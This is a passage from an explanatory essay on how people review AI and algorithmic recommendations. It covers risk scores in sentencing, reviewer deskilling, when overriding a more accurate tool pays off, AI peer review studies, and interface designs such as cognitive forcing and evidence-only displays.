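Judges, by contrast, have often relied on a tool less as time passed. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to use risk scores, which predict reoffending, when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the defendant out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases, and they appeared to use the scores less over the years.

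A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed their practice significantly at first, then returned to their previous habits, according to *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which draws on more than a million criminal cases. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another risk instrument, criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically.

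Judges probably differ from programmers because a risk score saves them very little work. A judge has to consider the case anyway, and ignoring the score adds no work. A programmer who rejects an agent's code must write it herself or ask the agent to try again.

Virginia's judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in prison added only nine. Judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency, and they kept doing so. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was four percentage points.

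The fall in reliance doesn't show that judges who ignored the scores decided well, even though the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety from the scores. Reliance can fall because people have noticed a tool's faults, or because they never wanted to change.

Judges do sometimes rely on a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for mistakes. If so, the tool lowers L, the loss the reviewer bears when an error escapes, which raises her checking threshold even if the tool is no more accurate than she is.

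Child-protection workers have shown that people can be selective about when they follow a tool. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had the caller's account, so they had evidence besides the score. The finding doesn't show that they caught most of the errors, or whether they got better or worse at this over time.

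People can come to rely more on a tool even when they know its faults. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI over time although they knew it was imperfect.

### How lost practice feeds on itself

Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skill because they no longer ran the plant by hand. The same loss of skill raises a reviewer's checking threshold, c / (d·L). If she is out of practice, she catches a smaller share of the errors when she checks, so d falls, and checking takes her longer, so c rises. With a higher threshold, she checks less and gets even less practice.

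In the running example, an escaped error costs the reviewer $50 and her threshold is 5%. Suppose the tool's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, and she stops checking for a year. After that year, a check would cost her $3 and catch only 60% of errors.

| | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $2 | $3 |
| Errors caught when she checks | 80% | 60% |
| Her checking threshold | 5% | 10% |
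| The organisation's threshold | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Organisation's cost per case if she checks a tool that is wrong 6% of the time | $4.40 | $7.80 |

If the tool's error rate now goes back up to 6%, perhaps because the organisation has started using it on unfamiliar cases, she keeps her habit of not checking, even though the improvement that justified it is gone. The organisation then pays $12 per case for escaped errors, whereas the same tool and reviewer used to cost it $4.40.

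The organisation's own threshold has also doubled, so with the reviewer it now has, less checking is the best policy over a wider range of error rates. A manager who looked only at current costs might therefore accept the decline, even though some retraining would make checks cheap and effective again.

The strength of this loop depends on how fast skill fades and whether checking is enough to maintain it. Finding faults in someone else's code and writing code are different skills, so a reviewer who checks every day may stay good at finding faults but slowly get worse at writing code.

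In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also suggest that poor oversight could make the models worse and so reinforce itself, because developers train models on human feedback. This is a position paper, and some of the research it cites is only distantly related to review work. For example, one study found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it is hard to say what that implies about missed errors.

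### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, they used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

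They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study's weakness is that it compared doctors before and after they started using AI, without a group who never used it, so anything else that changed that winter could look like deskilling. The workload rose from 795 examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

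The detection rate in the examinations with AI was about 25%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had the software, although trials usually find that such software raises detection. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that they did worse even with help, or something other than lost skill lowered the rates.

Three months also seems a short time for an endoscopist who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. She may have kept the ability but searched less actively because she was used to waiting for the software to mark something. That would be no better for patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but its figure of six percentage points is a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

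If the effect is real, it also complicates ordinary trials of AI. A hospital that compared examinations with and without AI after introducing it would have seen detection rates of about 25% and 22% and concluded that the software helped, even though both rates were lower than before the introduction. Wang and Baiocchi prove that trials that randomise each decision give a biased estimate of a tool's overall effect if outcomes steadily improve or worsen with past exposure to it.

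Newer experiments are better designed but mostly concern learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy records. However, the programmers failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had. They resemble the second generation of operators Bainbridge worried about, who would monitor plants they had never run by hand.

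Some people keep improving while they use AI. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that whether the players improved depended on how they chose to engage with it. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" doesn't get the practice that a chess player gets from studying why the engine prefers another move.

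### Separating habit from justified trust

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that would distinguish between most of these explanations. It randomly assigns reviewers, rather than cases, to four groups. One group has the tool for the whole trial, one never has it, one receives it on staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it on staggered dates. The software stays the same throughout. The table gives invented results for the sixth month.

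| Reviewers | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 72% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Had it for six months | 77% |
| Had it for six months and just lost it | 68% |

The tool's *immediate effect* is a gain of eight percentage points (80 minus 72). The *habituation effect*, the change after six months of use, is a loss of three (77 minus 80). A conventional trial would compare only the people who always had the tool with those who never did, so its result would be a gain of five points, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. The *skilling effect* is a loss of four points (68 minus 72), which is deskilling.

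In this design, new and experienced reviewers use the same version of the tool in the same month, so better software can't explain the habituation effect. The GitHub records lack this comparison. A negative habituation effect could still mean either that people have begun to accept everything or that they have begun to ignore the tool. To tell which, researchers would need the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. With six monthly periods, the design also needs at least 12 reviewers to put one in every group, and many more to measure anything precisely.

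An organisation that can't run such a trial could give newcomers and experienced reviewers the same proposals, some with planted errors. If the experienced reviewers approve more of the correct proposals and no more of the wrong ones, they have learned something about the tool. If they approve more of both, they may simply have got into the habit of saying yes. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups had similar training and ability.

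Auditing a sample of approved work is simpler, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 4% over a year, while its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The errors that reviewers miss drop from 2% of cases to 1.6%, so the audit shows an improvement. If the tool were then wrong in 10% of a batch of unfamiliar cases, reviewers would miss errors in 4% of the batch, twice the rate at the start of the year, when the tool was also wrong 10% of the time.

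## When accepting the tool's answer is the better choice

An audit of approved work counts the errors that reviewers let through, but not the correct answers they rejected. If the tool is better at the job than the reviewer, those rejections can easily do more damage than the missed errors.

### When reviewer and tool disagree

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their average results over 1,000 cases would be as follows.

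| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 190 | 10 |

The reviewer and the tool disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases, and the tool is right in 190 of those, or 83%. A conscientious reviewer who keeps her own answer whenever they disagree gets 200 cases wrong, four times as many as the 50 she would get wrong by accepting every answer from the tool without looking. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get 125 wrong. To improve on the tool, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it.

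The result doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. If the reviewer and the tool never made the same mistake, they would disagree in 250 cases and the tool would be right in 200 of them, or 80%. Any overlap in their errors raises that share. If they shared 30 errors, the tool would be right in 170 of 190 disagreements, or 89%.

Shared errors matter more when the reviewer and the tool agree. If their errors are independent, about 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong, but this rises to 3.7% if they share 30 errors. People seem to overlook this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people's tendency to misjudge how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of what the radiologists already knew. A reviewer who does this takes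 the tool's agreement as stronger confirmation than it is.

Overriding the tool can also make sense when the reviewer is probably wrong, if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the tool's answer is "no cancer", the reviewer suspects cancer, and neither's accuracy depends on whether the patient is sick. If half of the patients have cancer, she should override the tool if a missed cancer is more than 4.75 times as harmful as a false alarm (190 divided by 40). If only one patient in 100 has cancer, a missed cancer would have to be about 470 times as harmful, because nearly all of her suspicions would be false alarms.

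### Grounds for overriding

If a reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's and all mistakes are equally harmful, she should override the tool when she is more accurate than it is on the kind of case in front of her, even if she is less accurate overall.

A reviewer may have information that the tool lacks. If phoning the patient makes her 99% accurate in a few cases where the tool is still 95% accurate, she is right in 84% of their disagreements about those cases. The call-screeners in Allegheny County had this advantage because they knew what the caller had said. In the radiology experiment, contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

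A reviewer may also know where the tool tends to fail, but she can learn this only if she finds out which of its answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that few had given participants this chance to learn. Combining person and tool worked somewhat better in the studies that told people the outcomes, but those studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

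Finally, the tool may receive cases that it handles badly. If its accuracy falls to 70% on patients from a new clinic and the reviewer's stays at 80%, she is right in 63% of their disagreements and should start trusting her own judgement over the tool's. The disagreements also become more frequent, rising from 23% of cases to 38%, though she may need to see many cases before she notices.

These conditions may be hard to meet in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority of the people who answered each question were right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that the AI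 was right and the majority wrong on about 28%, three times as often.

Identifying that 8.9% perfectly would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. When the researchers chose between the person's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was, accuracy rose only to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the AI was least sure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors.

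Many of the questions required specialist knowledge the participants lacked, so experts would probably have had more to add. Even so, people outscored the AI on only one of the nine sets of questions, a test of spotting deception, and by one question out of 60.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool's good advice after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

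Abandoning a tool after it makes a mistake is sometimes reasonable. A fixed algorithm will repeat a mistake that a person might learn from, and a very odd error can be a sign that the tool can't handle the case well. But even the best forecaster is often wrong, so switching to a worse one after a few errors usually leads to more errors.

People also reject good advice without having seen the tool fail. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have done better to follow the 85% tool every time. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and so did the online fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied, largely because they overrated the precision of their own information. Seeing a tool's full record might overcome a reviewer's aversion to it, but an overconfident reviewer also needs to see her own record.

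People can also override an algorithm at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The paper also describes *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of aversion, in which lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

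### Teachers and a wrong mark

Experts can also show something like algorithm appreciation. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly labelled this mark as a colleague's or an AI's. Teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct. The proposed mark was too harsh for teachers whose piece had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose piece had one correct answer and deserved 2.

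| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22% (p = 0.003). Teachers were more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand if they thought it came from an AI. The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

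The label affected teachers' marks less than the proposed mark did. The proposed mark was only three points from the fair one. Even when it supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' marks were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, although they only had to count the correct answers.

It isn't clear why the AI label made a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as a more competent marker. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

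Every proposed mark in this experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often experts reject good advice. It does count against the idea that experts reject a tool's output simply because it comes from a machine. A version with some correct marks would show whether the same teachers also overrode those.

### People and tools together, on average

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two combined. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

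*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights a split that the averages hide. Combining the person and the AI beat the person alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The disagreement arithmetic predicts this if people override a better tool too readily.

Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor by the same researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results. Its 1,955 results from 420 papers show much the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work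 may have differed in other ways.

The loss may be somewhat exaggerated. Only 171 of the results include a test of the AI alone, and researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to do well. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also favours whichever side was lucky. An organisation has to choose in advance, when it may not know which is better. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

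AI does not always perform better than people, either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, researchers randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published findings. Teams that let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight did worse than teams that used it as an assistant, and the assisted teams did no better than teams without it. A stronger model might change that ranking, but an organisation that had accepted ChatGPT's answers would have got worse results.

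### AI reviews of scientific papers

Recent evidence suggests that AI can beat experts at peer review even when the experts are well paid and have plenty of time. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

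Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the *matched* condition it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the *tuned* condition it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and communication. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

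EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the tuned AI review beat the expert's in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, the choice depended on the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, and they chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human ones in an AI style or compared only reviews of similar length. These checks address the objection that an AI judge might simply prefer AI writing. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) passes on other objections, including that almost all of the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the fields.

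The editors also hadn't read the papers, so they could judge how helpful a review looked but not whether it was right. In a later check, GPT-5.5 was given the full papers and still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

The best evidence on accuracy is a separate audit that compared the reviews' claims with the papers. Claims were rated incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments of the matched AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of the human reviews (15.9%). An editor who sided with the human reviewer by default would pass on false claims at nearly three times the rate of one who sided with the AI.

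That audit can't show which flaws the reviewers missed. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published articles and asked four AI models to review them. The models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the original articles, and another recommended it for all of them. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. Hamroun didn't test human reviewers, who also miss major errors, so the study doesn't show that people would do better.

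King and Worthington's results better support accepting AI criticism of a draft than letting AI decide whether to publish it. Their study didn't measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or whether AI would make good decisions about what to publish.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A tool can make fewer errors than a reviewer and still do more damage. Suppose a reviewer makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and each costs $100, for a total of $20,000. The tool makes only 50 errors. Of these, 49 cost $100 each, but the other is a blunder that no person would make and costs $20,000, which brings the total to $24,900. Testing whether a real tool makes such blunders is slow, because an organisation would need to audit about 3,000 cases without finding one to be 95% confident that they happen less than once in 1,000 cases.

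Errors can also do more harm when many organisations share a tool. Suppose that human referees wrongly reject 20% of good papers, and that an author tries three journals. If the journals decide independently, all three will reject 0.8% of good papers. If they all use the same AI, which wrongly rejects only 5% of good papers but always the same ones, all three will reject that 5%, about six times as many, even though the AI is more accurate than the referees.

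People can also learn to exploit a tool that everyone uses. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers after it had seen an AI's review of them. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the science was no better. Good writing can sway human referees too, but an author can't test a draft on them in advance. Researchers could measure both problems by following the same papers through several journals, and journals could reduce both problems by using different models.

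Another reason not to accept every answer is that reviewers can lose their skill if they never practise, and someone may have to do the work if the tool fails. Suppose the reviewer decides one case in ten by herself to keep her own accuracy at 80%, when it would otherwise slip to 60%. This practice lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 93.5% while the tool is working. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only if the tool is unavailable more than about 7% of the time. This argument is also empirical, since it depends on how often tools fail and how fast skill fades. The averages in *AutoAnalysis* don't settle it, because the experiments behind them don't establish how working with AI affects skill over time.

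### Who ought to decide

Some people would want a person to decide even if the tool were more accurate in every respect. Turner accepts that AI may be able to do the part of peer review that improves papers, but argues that an accountable person should decide what a journal publishes, because that is a judgement about what a field ought to read. Evidence that the tool is accurate could not refute this argument, which is about who has the right to decide.

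A person doesn't necessarily have to review every answer. If a reviewer approves whatever the tool proposes, she can be blamed for a decision she didn't really make. A journal could instead hold its editor responsible for choosing the AI, monitoring its results and hearing appeals. Research can test whether people decide more carefully when they must answer for the outcome, but it can't settle whether an author is entitled to a human decision.

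The Greek teachers raised a similar issue. Of those who commented on their reservations about AI marking, three in four mentioned moral or ethical blind spots and one in four mentioned technical limits. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. Raising that girl's mark would make it a less accurate record of her answers, and would count as an error by the experiment's measure. Whether a teacher is right to raise it depends on what marks are for and who may adjust them, and making the marking tool more accurate wouldn't settle either question.

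## Changing what reviewers see and when they see it

An organisation that wants reviewers to use their own judgement can start by changing what they see on screen. It can hold back the tool's answer until the reviewer has reached her own, add reasons or a confidence figure, or show the evidence without the answer. These changes are fairly cheap, and researchers have tested most of them, though mainly in short sessions with people recruited online.

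### Making the reviewer think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Some hospitals and medical schools tried to teach it as a habit. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, one trial found that training in such strategies made mental health professionals more accurate on written cases, but another study found that it didn't reduce medical students' errors.

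*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) instead tested three designs that built the forcing into the display. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Design | What the reviewer does | What it targets |
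|---|---|---|
| Judge-first procedure | Records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise | Anchoring on the tool's answer |
| Forced delay | Waits 30 seconds for the AI's answer | Haste, since accepting at once is no longer possible |
| Advice on request | Clicks a button to see the AI's answer | Advice that arrives before she has thought |

Some of the other participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons straight away, and the rest had no AI. The next table shows how often people identified the ingredient to remove.

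| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate advice | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time with immediate advice. The forcing designs helped, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

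Forcing also did not raise accuracy over all the questions. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the questions. Where the AI was right, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If both effects stayed the same with a better tool, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the tool was wrong less than about 21% of the time. If missing one of the tool's errors did four times as much harm as losing a right answer, the break-even error rate would be about 6%. These are rough estimates, because the five-point loss is a small difference between rounded averages. Still, forcing has fewer errors to prevent as a tool improves, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

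Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for immediate advice). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This may partly be because people who believe a wrong suggestion have no reason to distrust the AI afterwards. The average difference in liking was small (3.62 against 3.78) and could be due to chance.

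When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The paper concludes that forcing mostly helps the first group, but its figures clearly support this only on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

Each design can also fail in daily work. Judging first uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to do the job before seeing the tool's answer. If she is in a hurry, she can enter any answer to get past the screen. During a forced delay, she can read email. If advice appears only on request, she can request it every time. The experiment took 15 minutes on average, so it can't show how soon people would start taking these shortcuts.

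### Later tests of forcing

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Judging first didn't protect the participants in the heart-sound trial either. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that forcing can even make automation bias worse.

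What the reviewer has to think about seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people were given writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

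Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it reduced overreliance less. An organisation that surveyed its staff to choose between these prompts might therefore pick the less effective one. The question about assumptions may work better because it directs people to where the plan could be wrong, but the experiment didn't establish this.

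A different weakness of advice on request is that people may not ask for it, even when it is good. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team ran an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot, a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to consult a "reflective" version instructed to ask about the person's reasoning rather than give answers.

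In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, people who had already paid £300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than people who had paid £30, although neither group could get the money back. The gap was 16 points among people who had to consult the chatbot. It didn't shrink significantly among those who could choose whether to consult it, or among those who used the reflective version.

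Required advice also reduced two other biases, but it made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. The chatbot sometimes identified the decoy and then recommended the option it was meant to promote. Making advice optional therefore limits the harm from bad advice but also the benefit of good advice, much the same trade-off as in the meal experiment.

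Dropouts weaken the comparison. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished, compared with 83% with optional advice, 70% with required advice and 65% with the reflective version, so the people who finished in each group may have differed in patience. When BIT took the chatbot away and asked two similar questions, the groups that had used it showed no less bias than the others, so any benefit had disappeared within minutes. Nobody seems to have followed reviewers through weeks of forced delays, advice on request or procedures that make them judge first to see whether the effects last.

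### Explanations and the cost of checking

Some tools explain their answers so that reviewers can notice bad reasoning and reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI's help improved results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further.

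People may think an AI is competent just because it gives reasons. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. Reading an explanation can also take as much effort as doing the task. If the question is about a passage of text, for example, a reviewer might as well read the passage.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that the effort of checking is the main issue, and that explanations help when they greatly reduce it. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone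 who traced it carefully would find the error.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were hard to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them across a maze is tedious.

The researchers then made errors almost impossible to miss by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only about three, so the true rate of following them could be several per cent, but it was clearly far lower than with the other displays.

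This account fits the checking threshold, c / (d·L). In the running example, the reviewer's threshold is 5%, so she doesn't check a tool that is wrong 4% of the time. If an explanation halved the cost of a check, her threshold would fall to 2.5% and she would start checking again. Escaped errors would fall from 4% of cases to 0.8%, and the organisation's cost from $8.00 per case to $2.60. An explanation that took as long to read as an ordinary check wouldn't change the threshold. If it also made her think the tool was more accurate, she would have even less reason to check.

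The maze is a favourable case, however, because a wrong answer always came with a visibly broken route. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer without any sign of which step fails. In professional work, the nearest equivalents to a broken route are probably a failing software test or a quotation that a reviewer can compare with its source. *AI Watchdog* mentions another, in which breaking a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify it. It also reports that showing people part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. Withholding information to make people think can therefore backfire if they need it to check the answer.

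The maze experiments lasted about 20 minutes. Reviewers might well stop tracing the routes after seeing hundreds of correct ones, but nobody seems to have tested this. The blue warning should remain effective for longer because noticing it takes almost no effort, though few real tools can mark their own errors so reliably.

### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can also do the research and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. This saves her some work without showing her an answer that might anchor her. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind on people who checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate.

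Their AI assistant broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The main comparison used the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, all 62% or less. The assistant's verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason to judge the sentences themselves. Different groups, averaging 72 people each, worked unaided or with one of nine displays. The table gives results for the main displays, with "better" and "worse" marking statistically significant differences from unaided raters.

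| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
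| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Cases for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters search results with quotations raised their overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy so much when it was wrong that overall accuracy was only 69.8%. These figures imply that raters with that display were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with the 61.5% they would have achieved alone.

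The damage from the fuller displays is well established (p < 0.001), but the benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain (p = 0.023). With nine displays to compare, there was about a one in five chance that at least one would differ that much from no assistance by luck.

The quotations probably helped by making the check better, which raises d in the threshold. They don't seem to have lowered c by saving effort, as the highlighted routes did, since every display made raters slower. Extra time alone can't explain the improvement, because raters spent longest when they saw only the search results, which didn't help. Quotations may also remain useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. But the tool still selects what the reviewer reads, and she may not think to look for a source it missed.

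Unusually, Jain and colleagues tested the displays again in a later round, when the same pool of raters was more practised. Unaided accuracy on these difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

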